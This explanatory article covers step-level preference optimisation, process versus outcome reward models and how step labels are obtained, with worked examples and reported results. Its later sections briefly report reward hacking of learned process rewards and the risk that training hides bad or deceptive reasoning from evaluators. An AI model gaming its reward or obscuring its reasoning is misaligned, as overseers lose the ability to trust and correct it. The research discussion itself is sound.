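# Step-level preference optimisation: why pairs must share a prefix, and whether process rewards can be learned from pairs

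## What are preference pairs, steps and prefixes?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a question and two responses, one of which a person or a program has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Step-level preference optimisation compares two candidate next steps of one solution instead of two whole solutions. It is used mainly for mathematics, code and agents (models that carry out a task through a series of actions), where a long response can go wrong in a single line. Most experiments that compare the methods date from 2024 and 2025 and used small models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Their scores help compare training methods but don't show what current models can do.

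### How a language model writes, and where a step ends

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next, given all the text so far. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

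Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ all the tokens before that one. $\pi$ is the policy, which in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) means a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy here is the language model. Because the response is drawn at random, the same model will usually give different answers if asked the same question twice.

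When a question needs working out, models write the working before the answer, and researchers call this working a chain of thought. Suppose a coat costs 40 euros, and a shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price. If a model is asked what the customer pays, a good response might be, "A quarter of 40 is 10, so the reduced price is 30. Tax is 10% of 30, so the total is 33." This solution has two steps. The prefix of a step is the question plus every step before it, and two different steps that continue the same prefix are siblings.

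*TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping long reasoning early, finds no agreed definition of where one step ends and the next begins. It lists four existing ways to split reasoning into steps: by token or sentence, at blank lines, at points identified by special markers or the model's own uncertainty, and by asking a model to make the splits. The usual default is to split at line or paragraph breaks. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites PRM800K, a large set of solutions with human labels on newline-separated steps, as precedent, but notes that few people have tested the choice directly.

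There is some evidence that the default of splitting at blank lines is tolerable. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), 82.2% of the segments between blank lines contained exactly one kind of mental process, and about 16% contained two. On a sample of 100 chains of thought, splitting by sentence instead raised the share of segments with a single process from 73.2% to 89.0%, but produced 63% more segments to label.

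Other researchers divide reasoning into steps by content. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) puts a boundary where the model gave a low probability to the token it sampled, on the reasoning that such a token marks a decision. *StepWiser* (2025) uses chunks that each serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation or checking an answer. For agents, a step is one action. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent sets the priority field of a form to "Low" when the goal called for "High".

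Where a solution is cut affects what can be learned from comparing siblings. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a training method that branches a solution into alternatives. If the text has line breaks, the method branches only there, because branching mid-word produces siblings that differ for trivial reasons of spelling or vocabulary.

### Learning from comparisons in two stages

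DPO simplifies an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people first compare pairs of responses to the same question. Researchers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that reads a question and a response and outputs a single score. They then train the policy to write responses that score well.

Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

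$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Scores of 2 and 1 give about 73%, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference between the scores matters. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the model as a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

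Write $y_w$ for the preferred response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser). The reward model's loss on one pair, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is close to zero when the reward model scores the winner far above the loser, and it grows as the order reverses.

In the second stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

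$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to the text in the comparisons it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards text that the reward model scores unreliably, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

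### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both stages with a single loss on the policy. For one pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ are its adjustable parameters. Logarithms are natural, and $\beta$ is the same constant that weighted the penalty. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the probability that the policy now gives a response, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. The log of that ratio, times $\beta$, is the implicit reward. It replaces the reward model's score in the earlier loss, so the policy also serves as its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from the two-stage objective, and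 the derivation requires both responses to continue the same text $x$.

For example, suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.04, and that after some training the policy gives them 0.03 and 0.02. The ratios of policy to reference probability are 1.5 and 0.5, with logs of 0.405 and −0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are about 0.041 and −0.069, a difference of 0.110. The logistic function of that difference is 0.5274, so the loss is −log 0.5274, or 0.640. This is slightly lower than the loss at the start of training, which was log 2, or 0.693, because the policy and the reference model were identical and both ratios were 1.

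With $\beta = 1$ the same probabilities would give a loss of 0.288, leaving much less to gain from moving further. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy travel a long way from the reference model, just as a low price on the penalty would. (Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and have probabilities far too small to write out, so software adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens.)

The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. If the policy's probabilities had fallen to 0.01 for the preferred response and 0.0067 for the rejected one, the loss would still be 0.640, even though the preferred response would be half as likely as before training. Training can therefore lower the probability of both responses, but the rejected one's by more, and Lambert treats this as one of DPO's core issues.

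### Values on a small tree

To compare two steps, we need some idea of what makes a step good before the solution is finished, and reinforcement learning has terms for this. *SPPD* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on step-level training, defines the state as the question plus the steps so far, and the action as the next step, which is appended to the text. The state is therefore the same as the prefix. Let the reward be 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

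When each state has several possible next steps, the steps form a tree. *TPO* (2024) describes how search methods build such trees by proposing several next steps from one state. The tree for the coat problem is small enough to work through by hand. It has two first steps, A and B, each followed by two possible second steps. The probabilities are invented.

| Prefix | Next step | Probability | Q-value | Advantage |
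|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A: "A quarter of 40 is 10, so the reduced price is 30." | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Question | B: "25% off and 10% tax make 15% off overall." | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Question + A | A1: "Tax is 10% of 30, so the total is 33." (right) | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Question + A | A2: "Tax is 10% of 40, so the total is 34." (wrong) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Question + B | B1: "But the tax is on the reduced price: 40 × 0.75 × 1.1 = 33." (right) | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 |
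| Question + B | B2: "15% of 40 is 6, so the total is 34." (wrong) | 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 |

The value of a prefix is the expected reward from there onward if the policy keeps writing. After A, the policy reaches the right answer with probability 0.8, so the value of "Question + A" is 0.8, and that of "Question + B" is 0.3. The value of the question alone is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The Q-value of a step from a given prefix is the expected reward after taking that step. Each step leads to exactly one longer prefix, and rewards come only at the end, so the Q-value of A is the value of "Question + A". The advantage of a step is its Q-value minus the value of the prefix it continues. It measures how much better the step is than the policy's average step from that prefix, so the advantages at any prefix, weighted by the steps' probabilities, sum to zero.

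All of these numbers depend on the policy. If we train the coat model until it never writes A2, the value of "Question + A" rises to 1, even though A is unchanged. B is a mistake, but its Q-value is 0.3 because this policy sometimes corrects it.

Nobody can list the whole tree for a real model, so researchers estimate a prefix's value by rollouts. They sample many completions from the prefix and count how many end correctly. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, took a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 500 questions and sampled 32 completions from successive positions in each answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the success rate rose from 54.2% at the start to 96.2% at 512 tokens along the correct answers, and fell along the incorrect ones.

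### Why step-level pairs are scarce

Pairs of whole answers are easy to make. A researcher samples several answers to a question, checks the final results, and pairs a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers continue the same text, the question. The two sides of a step-level pair must also share the earlier steps. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes the pairs used by an earlier method, Step-DPO. Each has a question, a run of correct early steps, and two versions of the next step, one right and one wrong. On the coat tree, A1 and A2 form such a pair, but A1 and B2 do not because they follow different first steps.

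Two independently sampled answers share text up to the first token at which they differ, which Li, Hong and Lan (2026), in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, call the divergence position. Jindal, Akuthota and colleagues (2026), in *The Path of Least Resistance*, sampled 40 answers to each of 500 MATH problems from a model with seven billion parameters. All 40 answers shared their first 32 tokens on 125 problems, their first 64 tokens on 63 problems, their first 128 on five, and their first 256 on none. Particular pairs may well agree for longer, since these counts require all 40 answers to match.

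Ji and colleagues instead stress the overlap between answers. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and found that the openings overlapped heavily. But the shared words typically restate the problem or set up the first steps, and they have little effect on whether the answer is correct. When Qwen-Math-7B continued from the first four tokens of correct answers, it succeeded 85.7% of the time, compared with 86.1% from the first four tokens of incorrect answers. A pair cut at the first difference would therefore often compare two harmless wordings. If the mistake comes in the seventh step, the researcher needs a better seventh step that follows the same six steps word for word, and a fresh sample will almost certainly have diverged by then. Yi and colleagues write that identical prefixes are "almost impossible to guarantee" with ordinary token-by-token sampling.

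Pairing steps from separate attempts is somewhat easier for agents that work on web pages, because different attempts can arrive at the same page. *What Broke & Why* groups the steps of many attempts by the page's address, a fingerprint of its contents and the goal, then pairs an action that passed a check with one that failed. The grouping ignores the actions that led to the page, so the two histories may still differ. Written mathematics has no equivalent of a shared page, so two derivations that reach the same equation in different words are different prefixes to the model.

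## How does a process reward model differ from an outcome reward model?

A process reward model (PRM) scores a solution one step at a time. It can learn from single solutions with a label on each step, so it doesn't need siblings, which are scarce. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a whole solution one score. Both are usually language models adapted to output a number between 0 and 1 instead of text, and both are also called verifiers.

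### Inputs, labels and losses

An ORM reads the question and the complete solution. Its label is usually whether the final answer is right, which a program can check when the correct answer is known. Write $y$ for the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $r$ for the ORM's score. The usual loss is the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORM}} = -\big[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big]$$

For a right answer, the loss reduces to $-\log r$, which is zero at a score of 1 and grows as the score falls. For a wrong answer, it reduces to $-\log(1-r)$, which penalises high scores.

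A PRM reads the question and the steps up to step $i$, and outputs a score $r_i$ for that step. Each step has its own label $y_i$, and the loss adds up the same expression over all $K$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls losses of this kind pointwise because each example has its own label and doesn't need to be paired with another. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, a pointwise score is meant as a probability, so a value of 0.9 has an absolute meaning. PRMs can also learn from pairs of steps.

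One solution to the coat problem starts with the mistake B ("25% off and 10% tax make 15% off overall") and recovers in B1 to reach 33. Its ORM label is 1. If the ORM's score is 0.7, the loss is 0.357, and training raises the score of the whole solution. A PRM with labels of 0 for B and 1 for B1, and scores of 0.4 and 0.9, has a loss of 0.511 + 0.105 = 0.616. Most of that loss comes from B, so training mainly lowers B's score.

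In practice, ORMs and PRMs differ mainly in their labels, because their inputs overlap. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained their ORM to predict after every step whether the final answer would be right. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained theirs to do so after every token and used the last prediction as the score. An ORM trained this way can also score an unfinished solution. *AutoPSV* (2024) includes a theorem showing that, with optimal training, this score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer.

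### Ranking, search and training

The simplest use of either model is best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N solutions and the reward model picks one. An ORM gives each solution a single score, but a PRM scores each step, so its scores must be combined before solutions can be compared. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them to get the probability that every step is correct. Taking the lowest score instead changed their result by less than a percentage point. Multiplying slightly disfavours long solutions because each extra step adds another factor below 1.

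A search uses the reward model to choose steps before the solution is finished. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and repeated this until an answer appeared. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting solutions. At test time, reranking after each step did slightly worse than reranking whole solutions.

In reinforcement learning, an outcome reward model gives one reward at the end of a solution, while a process reward model can give one after every step. Step-level rewards remove the need to infer which of twenty steps raised or lowered the final reward.

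### Three meanings of a step score

A high score on a step can mean that the step is correct (correctness), that the policy will probably reach the right answer from there (value), or that the step improved the chances of reaching it (advantage). These often agree, but they can differ. Suppose that in the coat tree the policy occasionally writes three other steps, each too rare to change the values already worked out. The probabilities are again invented.

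| Prefix | Step | Correct? | Value after the step | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "10% of 40 is 4." | Yes | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Question + A | "Tax is 10% of 30, which is 4." | No | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Question + B | "25% off 40 is 30." | Yes | 0.45 | +0.15 |

"10% of 40 is 4" is true but makes the policy more likely to charge tax on the full price. "Tax is 10% of 30, which is 4" is an arithmetic error that this policy usually corrects. "25% off 40 is 30" is true and recovers some of the chance of success lost at B, though failure is still more likely. If we label steps by correctness, we accept the two true statements. If we accept any step after which the value is above one half, we accept only the arithmetic error. If we require a step to raise the value, we accept only "25% off 40 is 30".

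Published methods use all three meanings, and some mix them. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) is about correctness. A good step must be accurate and easy to verify, but it may still lead in the wrong direction. *AutoPSV* labels a step by the relative change in a verifier's confidence. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) similarly subtracts the score at the end of the previous step from the score at the end of the current one. Uesato and colleagues labelled whether all the steps *so far* were correct, so "25% off 40 is 30" would count as incorrect because it follows B.

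### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task, using the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, defined as a false statement or a step that would have to be undone to reach the correct solution. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

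They measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error is the share of problems answered wrongly. The trace error is the share of right answers whose working contains at least one wrong step, according to human raters. For a policy trained on human-written solutions, with 96 samples per problem, the results were:

| How the solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
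| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The ORM did nearly as well as the PRM, and the raters disagreed too often for the gap in trace error to mean much. The 4.4% would be 0.6% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 8.3% if only one did. Surprisingly, the ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad working seldom produces a right answer.

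Rewarding the final answer directly led to more reasoning errors. A policy trained that way had a trace error of 12.4% even when an ORM chose among its solutions, and training against the ORM's scores instead reduced this to 5.5%. In one solution with a correct final answer, the policy gave "there are 2 days in a day" as its reason for doubling a daily number of face masks.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison using GPT-4, harder problems from MATH and far more labels. Their labellers called a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. At first the labellers graded several alternatives at each point of a solution, which are the siblings that step-level pairs require. The alternatives were repetitive and the work was slow, so this phase supplied only about 5% of the labels. Labellers then read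 complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. The team chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, because each was known to contain a mistake that the PRM had missed. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

On 500 held-out problems with 1,860 solutions each, the process reward model (PRM) picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model (ORM) and 69.6% for majority voting. On 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

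This comparison was not quite fair, since the ORM was trained on a different and much larger set of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small ORMs and PRMs on identical solutions, labelled by their large PRM instead of by humans. The PRMs still performed better at every amount of data. The same experiment suggests why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference. A small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and the PRM's advantage appears with more step labels.

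### Labels from rollouts

Because human labels are expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with labels computed from rollouts. It defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and used a model to write eight completions from each step. The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer, while the hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Both labels estimate the step's value, but only roughly with eight completions.

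They labelled about 440,000 solutions and trained a PRM on the hard labels. When used to pick one of 256 solutions generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for each MATH problem, the PRM reached 44.5% accuracy and an ORM reached 40.4%. The difference was smaller on GSM8K, at 93.2% against 91.8%. They also used the PRM to give a reward after each step in reinforcement learning, which raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training with an ORM raised it to 31.3%.

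To check the labels, Wang and colleagues annotated 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time with four completions per step, but less often with more completions. This can happen in the coat tree, where each completion after the mistake B has a 30% chance of reaching 33. B gets a positive label if at least one completion reaches 33, which happens 76% of the time with four completions and 94% of the time with eight.

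### Labels from model judges, and a comparison of all three

A third source of labels is a strong language model, asked whether each step is correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared this source with the other two by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from rollouts, from a judge (the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5) and from people. They tested the PRMs on best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven sets of problems, and on ProcessBench, in which a PRM has to find the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM that approves everything scores zero.

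| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge (on the same new data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels were clearly the best for finding mistakes, even though there were the fewest of them. In best-of-8 selection, the order of the last three rows is reversed, but the differences are small, and none of the four PRMs beat simple majority voting, which scored 66.2.

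Zhang and colleagues explain the weak F1 scores by the difference between value and correctness. Rollouts measure whether the policy can still succeed, and a capable policy often succeeds after a wrong step. Best-of-8 selection hides the problem because it checks only final answers, so a PRM loses nothing by approving bad working that ends well. Among ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the mistake in 3.8% of cases, and the one trained on human labels in 38.2%. (These are averages over four sets of problems, one of which contributed only seven cases.)

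The meaning of the label also affects how step scores should be combined. On the coat tree, A followed by A1 has values of 0.8 and 1, and B followed by B1 has values of 0.3 and 1. Multiplying the values gives the first solution 0.8 and the second 0.3, although both reach the right answer. The value after the last step already accounts for the earlier steps, and Zhang and colleagues found that this last score alone works best for PRMs trained on rollouts. For PRMs trained on labels from people or judges, the product and the minimum of the step scores work better.

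To reduce label noise, they kept only the solutions on which rollouts and the judge agreed about where the first mistake was, roughly 40% of the data. With this filter and a larger dataset, a 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of 73.5 at finding mistakes, and a 72-billion-parameter one reached 78.3. An ORM the same size as the larger PRM scored only 38.9 on this task, though it nearly matched that PRM at best-of-8 selection (68.9 against 69.3). OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to act as a judge, scored 87.9 at finding mistakes.

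### Evaluations from 2026

Rollout labels still do badly in newer tests. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a PRM trained on them averaged 27.7 on ProcessBench, with 38.8 on MATH problems and 17.9 on the harder OlympiadBench. An alternative label that favours steps moving the model towards the correct answer did better on all four of the benchmark's problem sets. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a PRM without step labels by distilling a language model's own ability to evaluate solutions.

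Finding the first mistake has become a standard test for PRMs, partly because their scores are noisy and hard to evaluate, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Save the Good Prefix*. But these comparisons have weaknesses. PRMs that output a graded score need a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the cut-off that gives the highest F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which makes those PRMs look better on that part. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, avoids this by choosing cut-offs on separate examples that it excludes from the evaluation. Another benchmark, PRMBench, is derived from PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes every model trained on PRM800K from that comparison.

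Evaluation is also moving beyond mathematics. *GPRM* (2026) includes a test in which the PRM must find the earliest critical error in the records of agents that do simulated household tasks, shop online or answer research questions. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for systems that look up documents as they reason. This PRM writes a rationale before its verdict, and checks both the logic of a step and whether the retrieved passages support it. Correctness is harder to determine in these settings. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action of an agent was correct, so researchers estimate correctness from eventual outcomes instead, which again confuses it with value.

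### Are step labels necessary?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, using step labels instead of one label per solution reduces the amount of data needed by much less than one might expect, given how much more information step labels seem to contain.

In their model every step earns a reward, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. Process supervision reveals each reward and outcome supervision reveals only the sum. To recover the hidden rewards, they take a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions and pick the one, $\hat r$, whose sums come closest to the recorded outcomes (by least squares). With probability at least $1-\delta$, for any policy $\pi$,

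$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the total predicted from the recovered rewards. $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of recorded solutions, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The coverage term $C(\pi)$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some action in some state more often than the policy that produced the data. Standard methods that observe every step's reward also need data in proportion to such a factor, so seeing only sums multiplies the data needed by at most some power of $H$. Naive analyses used the corresponding ratio for whole solutions, which can grow exponentially with length.

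The proof relies on states that many solutions pass through. Within one solution, recovered rewards that are too high before a state could be cancelled out by rewards that are too low after it. But if many beginnings and endings meet at that state, errors that vary between beginnings can't cancel against every ending, so some solutions' total rewards would be wrong.

This argument is much weaker for text. The state of a language model is the whole prefix, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when DPO treats each token as an action, the coverage factor is essentially the coverage factor for whole solutions. The same is true when each action is a step appended to the text. In the worst case, outcome supervision may still need little more data than process supervision, but both could then need an enormous amount. The theorem also assumes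 that the true reward function is among the candidates and that one fixed policy produced the data.

Another gap between the theorem and the experiments with human labels is that the theorem is about maximising the outcome. A solution that reaches 33 by way of B gets full marks, but those marks don't measure whether the working is sound, so they are not enough for someone who wants sound working as well as right answers. The trace errors that Uesato and colleagues measured are errors in the working.

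The same paper has a second result, about using rollouts to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. The advantages along a solution add up to the outcome minus a constant. On the coat tree, A and A1 add up to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, B and B1 add up to −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4, and both wrong solutions add up to −0.6. A policy that maximises advantages therefore also maximises the outcome, whichever policy wrote the rollouts. Q-values don't have this property. They would give A and A1 a total of 1.8, and a policy could collect another 0.8 by inserting an empty remark after A. Jia and colleagues construct a problem where the best policy under Q-values falls at least a third short of the achievable reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Math-Shepherd's labels estimate Q-values, and its step-by-step training still improved accuracy, so this failure doesn't always occur.

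### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

The best-known practical objection to PRMs comes from DeepSeek, whose report on a reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists them among the attempts that failed early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, summarises the reasons. General reasoning has no obvious division into small steps, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. A learned process reward also leads to reward hacking, in which the policy produces text that scores well without being good. The reward model then needs retraining, which takes resources and complicates the pipeline.

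The difficulties with defining and judging steps are specific to PRMs, but reward hacking affects any learned reward. DeepSeek avoided ORMs for this reason and instead used fixed rules to check the answer and its format. Its experience therefore supports checkable answers over learned scores more than it supports ORMs over PRMs. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that policies trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic flaws in the PRM. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues finds that PRMs often beat ORMs at selecting solutions and guiding search, where the policy stays fixed. It finds their advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps adapting to the scores and outcome rewards sometimes do better.

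Some researchers value process rewards for safety as well as accuracy. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argues that they directly train a model to reason in ways that people endorse, and that in mathematics this came with better performance instead of the usual loss. Uesato and colleagues add that a model judged on each action separately has less incentive to manipulate its evaluators, because an action's later effects don't change its reward. A LessWrong commenter objected that OpenAI's experiments tested capabilities and supported the safety claim only by analogy. Rewarding reasoning for how it reads could also make it less informative. Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning, especially where deception is possible. If a policy can earn the reward by changing what it writes without changing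 how it reaches its answer, training may remove the visible signs of bad reasoning but not the bad reasoning itself.

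## Does comparing whole answers already tell the model which step was wrong?

DPO on whole answers uses one label per pair and no label on any step. In principle, a model can learn from these labels which steps are wrong if it sees many answers that contain them. Models trained this way have identified some errors and missed others. Adding step labels has helped in some direct comparisons and made almost no difference in others.

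### Credit for each token

Because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, its implicit reward splits into one term per token:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

This is arithmetic, and it holds for any two models, whether or not either can recognise a mistake. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the terms mean once training has fully succeeded. Treat each token as an action $a$ that turns a prefix $s$ into a longer prefix $s'$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for a reward $r$ under the KL penalty, then

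$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

$V^*(s)$ is the highest expected reward any policy can achieve from $s$ onward, after subtracting the penalty. The right-hand side is an advantage because it measures how much the token improved the expected outcome. They also proved that any token-level reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model can be written in this form without changing the preferences it predicts.

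The coat tree illustrates this. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so that a right answer beats a wrong one 73% of the time. Suppose also that $\beta = 1$ and DPO trains on unlimited pairs of whole answers from the original policy. Adding up the token terms within each step gives the following.

| Step | Advantage under the original policy | Implicit reward after ideal DPO |
|---|---|---|
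| A (right) | +0.2 | +0.16 |
| B (wrong) | −0.3 | −0.29 |
| A1 (right, after A) | +0.2 | +0.14 |
| A2 (wrong, after A) | −0.8 | −0.86 |
| B1 (recovers, after B) | +0.7 | +0.58 |
| B2 (wrong, after B) | −0.3 | −0.42 |

The policy learns to penalise B and reward the recovery in B1, although neither was labelled. It can do this because B appears in 70% of the wrong answers and only 20% of the right ones, while A appears in 30% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones.

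A single pair of whole answers contains no information about which step was wrong. For that pair, DPO multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability by a factor of the same size, positive in the winner and negative in the loser. The model can learn to credit an answer's steps differently only from many pairs that share steps. Real solutions soon diverge, so the network has to generalise across similar steps that are worded differently, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

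### Do trained models find the errors?

Rafailov and colleagues tried this on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that they trained on comparisons of whole summaries to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers altered a correct summary to say that the offer was 250,000 for a management job. The token rewards changed noticeably at both alterations and stayed about the same elsewhere. This is promising, but the evidence is a few examples judged by eye, and the team asks for larger studies. The alterations also contradicted the post, which was part of the model's input, and that kind of error may be easier to detect than a faulty deduction.

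Indirect evidence also suggests that the token rewards are useful. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one model with ordinary DPO and used its token rewards to choose which tokens to train another model on. They kept the highest-scoring tokens of each preferred response and the lowest-scoring tokens of each rejected one. Training on 30% of the tokens beat the competing methods on three benchmarks, and the scoring model could be much smaller than the model being trained. However, their loss also dropped the reference model and corrected for length, so token selection may not explain all of the improvement.

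Later tests are less encouraging. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) examines DPO's token rewards on a pair of responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The rewards were nearly uniform across tokens. They were lower for some wrong tokens, such as an incorrect "13", but did not reflect subtler differences between the responses. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracks the tokens with the largest implicit rewards, positive or negative, over the course of training. The overall ranking gradually approached its final order, but only some of the tokens in the top 20% at earlier checkpoints were still there at the end.

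### Correct steps in wrong answers

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) argues that whole-answer comparisons work poorly for long solutions. The first mistake often comes midway, so rejecting the whole answer also lowers the probability of the correct steps before it.

How much this matters depends on the wording. If the winner and the loser both begin with exactly step A, the terms for A cancel in the DPO loss. If the loser instead begins with "A quarter off 40 leaves 30", they don't cancel, and DPO lowers the probability of a correct step. Other pairs can raise it again only if that step, or one the network treats as similar, appears often enough in winning answers.

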